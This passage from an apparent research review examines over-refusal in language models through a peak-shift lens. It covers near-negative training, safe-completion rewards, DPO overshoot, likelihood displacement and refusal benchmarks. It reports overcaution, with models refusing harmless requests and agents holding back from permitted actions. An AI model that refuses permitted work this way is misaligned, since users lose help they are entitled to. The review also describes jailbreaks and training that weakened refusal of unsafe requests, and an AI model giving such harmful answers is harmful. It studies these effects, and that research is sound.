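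All of these figures come from models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The scoring was automatic and looked for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so it counts a reply as a refusal even if the model apologises and then helps, and it misses refusals that are worded differently. These errors probably don't explain a difference as large as that between 95.8% and 1.0%, but they make small differences unreliable.

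López-Ávila and colleagues tested near negatives on both sides of the boundary, using pairs of political requests on the same topic, one for manipulation and one for something acceptable. They held back 1,539 pairs for testing. Adding about 5,000 acceptable requests of this kind to the training data cut refusals of the acceptable test requests from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the manipulative test requests fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%.

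The refusal rates imply that the language model became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In the signal detection model with bell curves of equal width, $d'$ rose from about 1.8 to 2.9. The language model's threshold also moved towards answering, but that alone cannot explain the result. If $d'$ had stayed at 1.8, a threshold high enough to reduce over-refusal to 4.2% would have reduced refusals of the harmful requests to about 54%.

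*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) reports a smaller benefit for jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a model into complying, often through role-play. Llama-3-8B-Instruct initially refused 20–22% of harmless requests written in the same style. It refused 74–84% after training on harmful jailbreaks alone, and 30–51% after training that alternated between harmful jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes. It also refused fewer plainly worded harmless requests when trained with the lookalikes (14–17%) than without them (32–36%).

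This experiment did not include a model trained on both harmful jailbreaks and ordinary harmless requests, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the resemblance. It does show that near negatives can help with requests that look quite different from them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* takes a related approach and reports that over-refusal falls if developers train the model to represent harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes differently before teaching it to refuse.

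Near negatives therefore work much as the similarity-based explanations predict. Only peak shift predicts that they should also increase refusals of the most alarmingly worded harmless requests, and this remains untested. None of these experiments rated how alarming the requests' wording was, and a fall in the average refusal rate could hide an increase for the most alarmingly worded ones.

### Changing the replies instead of the requests

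Kim and Kim kept the training requests the same and changed the refusals. A typical refusal starts with a statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and continues with a reason. They trained models on both parts or on either part alone. They also tried reasons that named the requested action, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal". The table gives the percentage of requests that two small models answered after training. The harmless requests come from XSTest and the harmful ones from the MaliciousInstruct benchmark.

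| Training replies | Llama 3.1: harmless | Llama 3.1: harmful | Mistral: harmless | Mistral: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and reason | 39 | 2 | 49 | 0 |
| Statement only | 48 | 2 | 56 | 1 |
| Reason only | 71 | 6 | 75 | 6 |
| Reason only, naming the action | 80 | 5 | 83 | 8 |

Training on reasons alone greatly reduced over-refusal but slightly increased harmful answers. A larger model judged the replies and counted partial refusals as refusals, so these results don't depend on whether a reply included an apology.

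Peak shift cannot explain the difference between the rows, because the S+ and S− were the same in each. The wording of the opening seems to matter more. Moving the refusal statement from the start of the reply to the end raised Llama's answers to harmless requests from 39% to 60%. Using 15 different statements instead of one raised them to 55%. When Kim and Kim started every reason with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered 44% of harmless requests, compared with 71% when the same reasons had no greeting.

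One possible explanation is that when refusals share a fixed opening, the model learns the same response to many different harmful requests, so any word in those requests can become a cue for refusing. A reason for refusing varies with the request, so the model can't produce it as easily from one alarming word.

Kim and Kim tested the link between refusal and individual words using "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". They trained five models on the same 256 harmful requests and assigned each model one of the words. In each model's training data, the replies to the roughly 51 requests containing its assigned word included refusal statements, while all other replies gave only reasons. On harmless requests containing its assigned word, each model's answer rate was then 6 to 17 percentage points lower than the average of the other four models.

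This is direct evidence that incidental cues can affect refusal, since the models differed only in which word occurred with the refusal statement. The effect was modest, and the smallest difference was three requests out of the 50 tested per word. Every model trained with refusal statements also answered fewer harmless requests about money than the model trained on reasons alone, so some of the effect was not specific to the assigned word.

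The advantage of reasons also appeared without fine-tuning. Kim and Kim put a few example conversations in the prompt, including two about unsafe requests. Llama answered 52% of the harmless XSTest requests when the unsafe examples contained a statement and a reason, and 81% when they contained only reasons. A few examples in the prompt can therefore change how often a model answers harmless requests, although its training determines how it uses them.

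The replies to harmless requests in the training data also affect over-refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 5,000 harmless requests, first with answers from an existing dataset and then with Qwen's own answers. Switching to Qwen's own answers reduced refusals on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%. They also checked that these answers were not refusals, so better filtering may explain part of the improvement. But the requests were almost identical in both cases, which again leaves little for peak shift to explain.

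### Rewarding reasoning and safe answers

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) argue that this reasoning often just supports a response the model would have given anyway. They used reinforcement learning to make a small model consider harmful interpretations of a request before deciding how to respond. On harmful requests, the model earned a reward for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning, up to a limit, and a separate reward for giving a safe final answer. On harmless requests, it earned a reward for being helpful.

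Kim and Kumar's score, which has a maximum of 1, combines how often a model resists attempts to trick it into harmful answers with how often it answers borderline but harmless requests. Their model scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a model trained without a reward for its reasoning. A model trained with the two rewards added together and applied to the whole reply scored 0.910.

The intended benefit is better discrimination, because a model that has identified what a harmful reading would involve can check whether the request fits it. The combined score does not show how much of the gain came from fewer refusals. The model is also small, with only 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment does not directly test peak shift, because it did not vary how similar the requests were.

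OpenAI's safe-completion training changes the choice between refusing and complying. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method, which the company used for GPT-5. Each reply gets a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

Suppose a user asks about the methods of car thieves. In this made-up example, detailed instructions get $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal gets $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.1, and a general overview gets $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$, for 0.6. The reward therefore favors helping as far as is safe. If the model can't safely help at all, it still gets a higher reward for explaining why and suggesting an alternative than for just refusing.

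Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two models that were otherwise trained alike, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training made safe replies slightly more helpful for benign and ambiguous requests, and more helpful by over one point on a four-point scale for malicious requests. In a separate test on requests related to wrongdoing, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

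These are mainly measures of helpfulness, so they don't show directly how much over-refusal fell. The largest gain was on malicious requests, where a more helpful reply can still be a refusal. The gain on benign requests, where over-refusal occurs, was small. A test on 620 biology prompts, some of which only looked dangerous, is somewhat more relevant. The method increased helpfulness on that test by about half a point without reducing safety, but this average includes the dangerous prompts.

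Safe-completion training also makes peak shift harder to measure. A model trained this way can give partial answers, so it may withhold more detail as requests become more dangerous without ever refusing outright. Researchers would then need to measure how much it withholds instead of how often it refuses.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity while it replies, making its refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests it refuses. This could make needless refusals more useful, but it isn't designed to prevent them.

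### Requests more extreme than the training set

No published study appears to have trained a model to refuse requests at a known level of harm and then measured how firmly it refuses more harmful ones. The politics experiment by López-Ávila and colleagues is a partial exception. After training, the model refused 84.8% of harmful political requests and gave safe replies to 99.9% of other harmful requests, many of them arguably worse. The higher figure does not establish that the response is strongest beyond the S+, because the model already replied safely to about three quarters of the other requests before training, and the two percentages measure different things. The experiment also did not arrange the requests by severity, so it could not show a peak.

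*RefusalBench* (2025) uses test items graded by the quality of the evidence rather than by harm. Models had to answer questions from supplied documents, and refuse when flaws in the documents made a reliable answer impossible. All the models refused more often as the flaws became more severe. Refusal rates rose by an average of 47 percentage points from low to medium severity, but GPT-4o's rose by only one point from medium to high on one of the two test sets. The gradient is monotonic and sometimes levels off, with no sign of a decline. But the models were already trained, and nobody knows where the test items lay relative to what they had learned.

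*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) comes closer to providing the material needed for a direct test. It labels prompts by the severity of harmful content, such as hate or violence, and compares this with the severity of the replies, but the replies again come from models that had already finished training.

Researchers could sort requests into five levels of harm and train two copies of an uncensored model, one to refuse level 3 and the other to refuse level 3 and answer level 2. They would then compare the log-odds of refusal at every level. If peak shift occurs, the second copy should refuse level 4 most firmly, while the first should refuse level 3 most firmly. If both copies refuse level 5 most firmly, the cause is more likely to be what the model had already learned about harm, or a tendency for refusal to keep rising with harm, as responses to a sound can rise with its loudness.

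## Preference-training experiments that overshoot or undershoot a trait

### Three headings preferred to two

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment that resembles Hanson's work with pigeons. The paper tests whether a model can improve by learning to prefer a mediocre answer to a worse one, beginning with a trait that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings.

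Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote an average of 5.9 headings when prompts asked for bold sections. Geng and colleagues also had it write answers with an exact number of headings, such as two or three, then trained it on those answers with either SFT or DPO.

| Training | Headings in the imitated or preferred answer | Headings in the rejected answer | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
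| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |

In form, this experiment matches Hanson's design, with three headings as the S+, two as the S−, and SFT on three headings as the group that saw no S−. When Hanson's S− was 10 nm from the S+, the birds' preference shifted by about 10 nm. A comparable shift here would give four headings, but the model's count rose to 81. In one example, the count went from 5 to 89 because the model bolded almost every word and each bold word counted as a heading.

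The pairs with equal numbers of headings help explain this. If DPO pulled the model towards the preferred answer, training on these pairs should have moved it from 5.9 headings towards 3, but it ended at 6.1. Whether the preferred answer had more or fewer headings than the rejected one seems to have mattered much more than how many it had.

Overshoot also occurred without any rejected answers, when a model trained to imitate answers with nine headings produced an average of 24.6. A minority of answers with far more headings could account for this average, since a model that has just put several words in bold may well continue. For example, the average would be 24.6 if four fifths of the answers had 9 headings and the rest had 87.

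### Answers as stimuli

Hanson varied the light and measured one response to it, whereas Geng and colleagues kept the prompt the same within each pair and varied the answer. Their design is more like feeding a pigeon for pecking at a light three times but not for pecking twice.

The parallel works better if the answers themselves are the stimuli and the response is a score that the model learns to give them. DPO has such a score built in. As *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) sets out, the implied score of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

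$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $\pi$ is the model now, and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer sets. An answer's score is positive if training has made it more likely. DPO widens the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers.

The model should settle near four headings if the score peaked there, but if the score keeps rising with the number of headings, it should add them until something else stops it. An average of 81 fits a monotonic gradient much better than a modestly shifted peak.

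The shape of the score is inferred, because Geng and colleagues counted only the headings the model produced. Researchers could check the shape by computing the score for ready-made answers with 1 to 20 headings. If there is peak shift, the score would peak slightly above three headings and then decline.

The effect may also be unusually large. Geng and colleagues tried several training settings and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. If "best" meant the most headings, as the aim of the experiment suggests, the other settings would have produced a smaller increase.

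### Why the difference between two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of how a model can move past both answers in a pair, using logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. A student with weights $\theta_0$ sorts points $x$ into two classes, and ideal weights $\theta^*$ determine the correct classes. When the points are randomly scattered, the student's accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta_0$ and $\theta^*$. At 80% accuracy, the angle is 36 degrees.

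Two teachers, with weights $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, label every point. Suppose that the better teacher is right 70% of the time and the worse one 60%, so both are worse than the student. Training raises the probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the worse teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. When they disagree, the student moves towards the better teacher's label. Averaged over all points, and with both teachers' weights scaled to length 1, each update is proportional to

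$$\theta_c - \theta_r$$

The better teacher is closer to the ideal than the worse one, so the difference between them points partly towards the ideal, even when both are poor. The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors. With many dimensions, these errors are nearly at right angles to the student's own, so at first they do little harm. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve this student.

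The improvement doesn't last if training continues. When the errors of the student and both teachers are exactly at right angles to each other, the student's accuracy rises from 80% to only about 80.2% before it starts to fall. After very long training, the student's weights point almost entirely along $\theta_c - \theta_r$, and its accuracy approaches 57%, which is below even the worse teacher's. Geng and colleagues therefore describe a "sweet spot" in training length.

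The update doesn't depend on the student's current weights, so each update pushes in the same direction however far the student has already moved. In Blough's model, learning stops when the response is correct. DPO falls between the two, because its updates shrink as the gap between the scores widens but never reverse.

The theory therefore explains why the model can change in the right direction, but it doesn't imply that the model will change by the right amount. It also concerns accuracy, which depends on the direction of the weights and not on their size, whereas the problem with headings is only the size of the change.

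Other traits did not overshoot in the same way. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller model, its average score on eight benchmarks rose only from 63.9 to 64.3. In a larger set of experiments, the benefit levelled off once the preferred answers were about 0.55 points better on a five-point quality scale. Getting better at mathematics is not as simple for a model as putting almost every word in bold.

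### How a penalty limits the overshoot

Developers' usual penalty for drifting from the original model can limit an overshoot. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard form, in which training maximizes the average of

$$R(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $R$ is the score for an answer, and a larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty. The best possible model under this formula gives each answer a probability proportional to

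$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Preference training reweights the starting model's own answers, favouring those with high scores. An answer that the starting model would almost never give needs a very high score to become common.

For example, suppose the number of headings follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5.9, and each heading adds one point to the score. The table shows the average number of headings after training.

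| Penalty strength $\beta$ | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average headings | 7.2 | 9.7 | 16.0 | 43.6 |

The score has no peak in any of these cases. The average stops where the penalty balances the reward, so a score that only rises can still produce a modest overshoot when the penalty is strong. An experimenter who saw only the final average could mistake this for peak shift. Weakening the penalty would distinguish the two, because the model should move further if the score keeps rising but stay near the maximum if the score has a peak.

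*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that, with no penalty, the best model gives all its probability to the highest-scoring answer. With a penalty, the outcome also depends on how much the starting model's answers vary. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that the change in a trait depends on how closely the trait and the score vary together among those answers. If the starting model always wrote six headings, reweighting its answers could not change the number of headings.

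The penalty in the headings experiment was probably weak. Geng and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 5 or 10, which looks high, but they averaged the log-probabilities over the length of each answer. For an answer of 500 tokens (words or parts of words), a $\beta$ of 5 is therefore equivalent to 0.01 in the usual formula. Developers can find weak penalties attractive. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), weakening the penalty generally improved two models' results on a test of instruction following, up to a point.

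A KL penalty doesn't guarantee safety either. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs an example in which the learned score is wrong about one bad action and, over a range of penalty strengths, DPO shifts much of the model's probability to that action.

### Undershooting a requested emotion

Kim and Khalid (2026) found the opposite problem in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*. They used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write with a requested emotional tone, specified by its valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how energetic it is), each between −1 and 1. For each prompt and target, the model before DPO wrote several candidate answers. A separate program rated their emotion, and the answer closer to the target became the preferred one.

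Kim and Khalid then raised the requested valence from −1 to 1. The actual valence changed by only 0.26 for each unit requested, and arousal by only 0.13. Both figures would be 1 for a model that followed the request exactly. The direction was usually right, with a correlation of 0.94 between requested and actual valence, so correlation alone would not have revealed the undershoot.

Kim and Khalid blame the candidates. Even the most extreme candidate for a prompt had an average valence of only about 0.22 in either direction, so DPO had no strongly positive or negative candidates to reinforce. When they spread the targets evenly over the range and sampled more candidates with more randomness, the valence figure rose to 0.40. Qwen3-8B reached 0.44 with the same changes. Arousal hardly improved in Llama, whose candidates remained calm. The experiment changed the targets, the number of candidates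 and the randomness together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. No human readers checked the emotions.

A lack of extreme examples cannot be a sufficient explanation for undershoot, because Geng and colleagues' model produced 81 headings after seeing pairs with at most three. The designs differ in several other ways:

- In the headings experiment, more was always better. Kim and Khalid rewarded closeness to a target, so an answer could lose by being too emotional.
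- Many of their original targets were nearly neutral, which gave the model few lessons in being extreme.
- They used only pairs in which one answer was clearly closer to the target, and a narrow range of candidates would have supplied few such pairs.
- Headings are easy to multiply, while valence has a fixed maximum.

Whether this counts as undershoot also depends on the reference point. When asked for a valence of 1, the model produced about 0.19, which is far below the request but close to the most extreme candidates it could have learned from. The output stayed near the model's S+ and showed little sign of peak shift.

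### When the preferred answer loses probability too

DPO widens the gap in probability between the preferred and rejected answers, but the preferred answer doesn't have to become more likely. Both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further, and the lost probability then goes to other answers. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability.

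The demonstration used single prompts and one-word answers. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. Much of the lost probability went to "Yes". In other cases it went to a harmless answer, such as "yes" without a capital letter.

Part of the explanation is geometric. Each token has a vector, and the model favours tokens whose vectors match its internal activity at that point. Training moves this activity towards the preferred token's vector $W_+$ and away from the rejected token's vector $W_-$. The score of any other token $z$ therefore changes in proportion to

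$$W_z \cdot W_+ - W_z \cdot W_-$$

This has the same form as Ghirlanda and Enquist's overlap formula for peak shift. Suppose the vectors lie on a line, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. The difference between "No" and "Never" is 1, so the score for "Yes" changes by 1, "No" by −1 and "Never" by −2. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains the most because it is furthest from "Never".

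Likelihood displacement therefore closely resembles peak shift mathematically. Something beyond the S+, on the side away from the S−, increases most, and the S+ itself can lose strength, as it does in Spence's theory. But this example is the straight-line case, in which the formula gives no peak. Real vectors have many dimensions, and training also adjusts them in favour of the preferred token, so displacement doesn't always occur.

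Displacement can also reduce refusal. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations prevented the fall. An S− close to the S+ therefore led to too little refusal here, which does not explain over-refusal.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, describes another way that probability can move to the wrong outputs, called the "squeezing effect". Pushing down a rejected token raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely token gains the most. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) explains that the effect becomes destructive when training keeps suppressing a rejected answer that is already very unlikely. Squeezing favours outputs that were already likely,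 even if they do not lie on the far side of the preferred answer from the rejected one, so it resembles peak shift less than the geometric effect does.

The causes are still under discussion. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several proposed explanations, including similar answers, the initial fine-tuning, limited model capacity and squeezing. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of the fall to a few outlier tokens within an answer. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) found severe falls for a significant portion of preferred summaries after only one pass through the data, and its modified training method reduced them.

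### Amplified habits of style

Preference training can also strengthen traits that no developer chose. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that fine-tuning on people's preferences made answers longer and amplified the traits people rewarded.

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, found that the frequency of "rather than" in language technology papers rose from 0.13 per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026. When GPT-6-sol wrote papers from the titles and abstracts of 2019 papers, it used the phrase 1.98 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.11 in the originals. Both the raters behind public preference data and open reward models favour the phrase. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that comparisons of single answers reward each use but don't measure how annoying the phrase becomes over a whole text.

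That would be over-optimization of a flawed score, which doesn't require a displaced peak. But the evidence that preference training is the cause is mixed. Zamaraeva and colleagues also tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model with published training stages, and found that the phrase was no more common after preference training than after SFT.

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, reports a similar result for a wider set of features. Across 13 models, headings were on average about 169 times as frequent as in ordinary human text, and bullet points about 31 times. Four comparisons between a base model and its instruction-tuned version found no statistically significant difference, but the tests could easily have missed one, since even a thirteenfold rise in average overuse in one pair did not reach significance. Mahapatra attributes the overuse mainly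 to people asking chatbots for explanatory writing, which contains more headings and lists than text in general.

Differences between developers' models suggest later training as a cause. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words from GPT-4.1, 9.09 from Claude Opus 4.6 and none from Meta's Llama models. It attributes the gap to training on human feedback, although the models also differ in other ways. None of these studies varied a rejected example while holding the preferred one fixed, so they can show amplification but cannot identify peak shift as its cause.

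### Turning up a trained trait

Researchers can also strengthen a trait in a finished model and see whether it keeps growing. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained fixed adjustments to models' internal activity that produced nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language or persona. They then scaled each adjustment up and down in 18 models. At least 90% of the trained effect remained when the adjustment was between 0.80 and 1.34 times its original strength, and at least half remained between 0.61 and 1.86 times.

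The behaviours weakened when Gröger and colleagues pushed the adjustments much further in the trained direction. The resulting curve has a peak, but its high region surrounds the trained strength, and the training included no S−. They also measured how well the answers showed the target behaviour. An answer already entirely in French can't become more French, so this test would not reveal an overshoot of the kind seen with headings.

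Other experiments used steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it writes. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) found that personality traits rose steadily with the strength of the vector, but the analysis excluded settings that made the text much less fluent by a statistical measure. *ORBIT* (2026) included such settings when it tested a combination of humour and flattery. With a standard method, the trait score peaked at twice the normal strength, while coherence dropped from 92 to 73. *ORBIT*'s own method rotates the activity instead of adding to it. With this method, the score was still rising at four times the normal strength, and coherence stayed at 89 or above.

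A decline in the trait at high strength may therefore mean only that the model is no longer writing coherently. To treat the decline as evidence that the model generalizes by similarity, as pigeons do, researchers would have to show that its answers were still coherent where the trait began to weaken.

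## Deployed models: refusal benchmarks and reported overcorrections

Developers rarely publish the examples they use to train a model to refuse, so researchers study deployed models by sending them test requests and counting the refusals.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten harmless requests, 25 for each of ten types. Some contain a word with a second, harmful meaning, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Others apply a violent word to a harmless target (killing weeds), describe violence in a video game, or involve nonsensical discrimination, such as asking why white grapes should not have children. *XSTest* also includes 200 unsafe counterparts made by small edits, such as changing a question about killing a Python process to one about killing a person.

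*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to write and screen its test requests. Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote harmful requests and rewrote each one as five harmless requests that models might still refuse. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe, which left 80,000 requests. A hard subset consists of about 1,000 of these, each refused by at least three leading models.

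*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to generate harmless requests that sound dangerous. One model writes a request, a second judges whether it is unsafe, and the first uses that feedback to try again. A request is kept only if at least one model in a test pool refuses it and another model confirms that it is harmless. People then checked the roughly 1,100 requests in the final test set.

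Selecting requests that models refuse makes a test harder, but it makes the refusal rate a poor guide to how often ordinary users meet a refusal. It can also concentrate labelling mistakes, because models are more likely to refuse requests that really are harmful. Cui and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the rewrites were still harmful, about 1.8% of those that passed the vote would be harmful too, although they think the true share is lower. At 1.8%, about 1,400 of the 80,000 requests would be harmful, which is more than the number in the whole hard subset. Some of the refusals in that subset may therefore be correct.

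The scoring method also affects the results. Röttger and colleagues read every reply and sorted it into full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. Automatic searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" take less work, but one counted GPT-4's condolences about a dead hamster as a refusal. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used a model as the judge. DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5% of their requests under yes-or-no scoring, but with 99.7% when safe partial answers also counted.

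### From Llama 2 to the models of 2026

Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, became the best-known case of over-refusal. With its original system prompt, the largest version fully refused 38% of the harmless XSTest requests and partly refused another 22%. It refused a question about where the British prime minister's office was, and it fully or partly refused every question that placed violence in a safe setting such as a game. It also fully refused all but one of the benchmark's 200 unsafe requests.

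Later Llama models refused much less. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, the refusal rate of the 70-billion-parameter version fell from 96% in Llama 2 to 38% in Llama 3 and 3% in Llama 3.1. Other developers' models still over-refused on newer tests. In 2025, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half of the requests in FalseReject.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran the same benchmarks on six models in August 2026. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other developers agreed. The table shows refusals as a percentage of all requests. HarmBench, in the last column, contains harmful requests.

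| | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard | FalseReject | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, refused by the model | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 59.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, blocked by a filter | 1.2 | 17.4 | 13.0 | 34.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 82.2 |

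XSTest is now too easy to tell these models apart, but the newer tests still produce many refusals.

The FalseReject column bears on whether refusal peaks at harmless requests with very alarming wording. The benchmark was built by searching for such requests, yet every model refused far fewer of them than of the truly harmful requests. A few individual requests could still be at a displaced peak of refusal, but the benchmark as a whole is not.

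### Do models that refuse more harm also refuse more harmless requests?

Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusals of harmful and harmless requests, as expected if models differ mainly in their thresholds for refusing. Later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer requests of both kinds. Refusals of the hard harmless requests fell from 57% to 38% and then 13%, but the last version refused only 62% of the harmful requests. By contrast, Gemini 1.5 refused more requests of both kinds than Gemini 1.0.

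In Jordan's figures, the rank correlation across the six models between refusals on the hard OR-Bench requests and on HarmBench is also 0.89, if Opus 5's blocked requests count as refusals. Under the signal detection model, their thresholds span about 1.2 standard deviations, while $d'$ ranges only from 1.8 to 2.6. Six models are a small sample, but they seem to differ more in how readily they refuse than in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

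*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff*, a May 2026 audit, found almost no correlation (−0.03) between needless refusals and harmful answers, whereas a moved threshold should produce a negative one. However, this result depends heavily on one model. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 41% of the harmless OR-Bench requests and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of the harmful ones. Without it, the correlation in the published OR-Bench figures is about −0.38, which is in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

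The audit also used a different measure, counting a reply to a harmful request as a failure only if the reply itself was unsafe, so a model could pass by correcting a harmful premise instead of refusing. Its two judge models' judgments correlated at 0.99 on refusals but only 0.36 on which replies were harmful. This noise in the harm judgments makes a real relationship harder to detect.

Some models, however, refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. Cui and colleagues found that the GPT-4 models refused about as few harmless requests as the last GPT-3.5 Turbo but were much safer. In *BioFirewall* (2026), which tested models on screening biological sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 71 of 100 stand-ins for toxins and 18 of 100 harmless sequences, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 and 37. Opus 4.8 refused more of the toxin stand-ins and fewer of the harmless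 sequences, so it must have been better at telling them apart.

Models that act as agents also tend to err towards caution. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), models had to decide whether to go ahead with an action or hold back. They held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, and proceeded in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. Extended reasoning did not reduce over-refusal in Gemini 3.5 Flash, which wrongly held back in 9 of 56 cases with minimal reasoning and 19 of 56 with extended reasoning.

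A moved threshold can explain most of these differences between models, and better discrimination can explain the exceptions. But the correlation cannot rule out peak shift, because the two refusal rates could still rise and fall together if every model had a displaced peak.

### Requests graded by risk

A biology benchmark from May 2026 comes closer to a generalization gradient. It is also called *RefusalBench* but is unrelated to the 2025 test with flawed documents. It contains 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ mainly in whether the target is an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one from a toxin or a tightly controlled pathogen. A separate set of 15 requests openly asks for help causing harm. The table gives the percentage of requests refused by six of the 19 models.

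| | Human protein | Dangerous pathogen | Toxin or controlled pathogen | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9 | 91.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 96.2 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 87.7 | 100 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 54.0 | 81.7 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 2.6 | 17.0 | 96.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3 | 15.7 | 42.1 | 10.7 |

A different refusal threshold alone also cannot explain the difference between Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.5. The two models refused similar shares of the riskiest research tasks, but GPT-5.5 also refused more than half of the tasks about ordinary human proteins.

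For most models, refusal rises with risk and is highest for the openly harmful requests. GPT-5.4 Mini is an exception, because its refusals peak at the third level and then drop, as peak shift could predict. But the scoring method also changed after the third level. Three judge models scored the research tasks and counted deflections as refusals, while the openly harmful requests were scored by searching for refusal phrases, which can miss hedged refusals. The openly harmful requests also came from different templates, so the drop may not be due to risk at all.

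Even a clean decline would not establish peak shift, because nobody outside the companies knows where the training requests lie on this scale. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5.4 Mini mostly on requests about toxins, a peak there would be at the S+, not shifted away from it. Röttger and colleagues had the same problem with Llama 2. They suspected that words such as "killing" had appeared mostly in unsafe requests during its training, but they could not check because Meta had not published the data.

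The kind of help requested also matters. When the target was an ordinary human protein, Anthropic's models refused 10% of requests to predict its structure but 84% of requests to design an enzyme. Jordan found a similar effect on other subjects, using 265 requests for usable content, such as instructions or code, that a model had refused only some of the time. After Jordan rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic, 263 drew no refusals in four attempts. The experiment had no control that reworded a request without changing what it asked for. Still, it suggests that these models respond to what an answer would let someone do, which ranking topics by how alarming they are would not capture.

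### Filters and instructions

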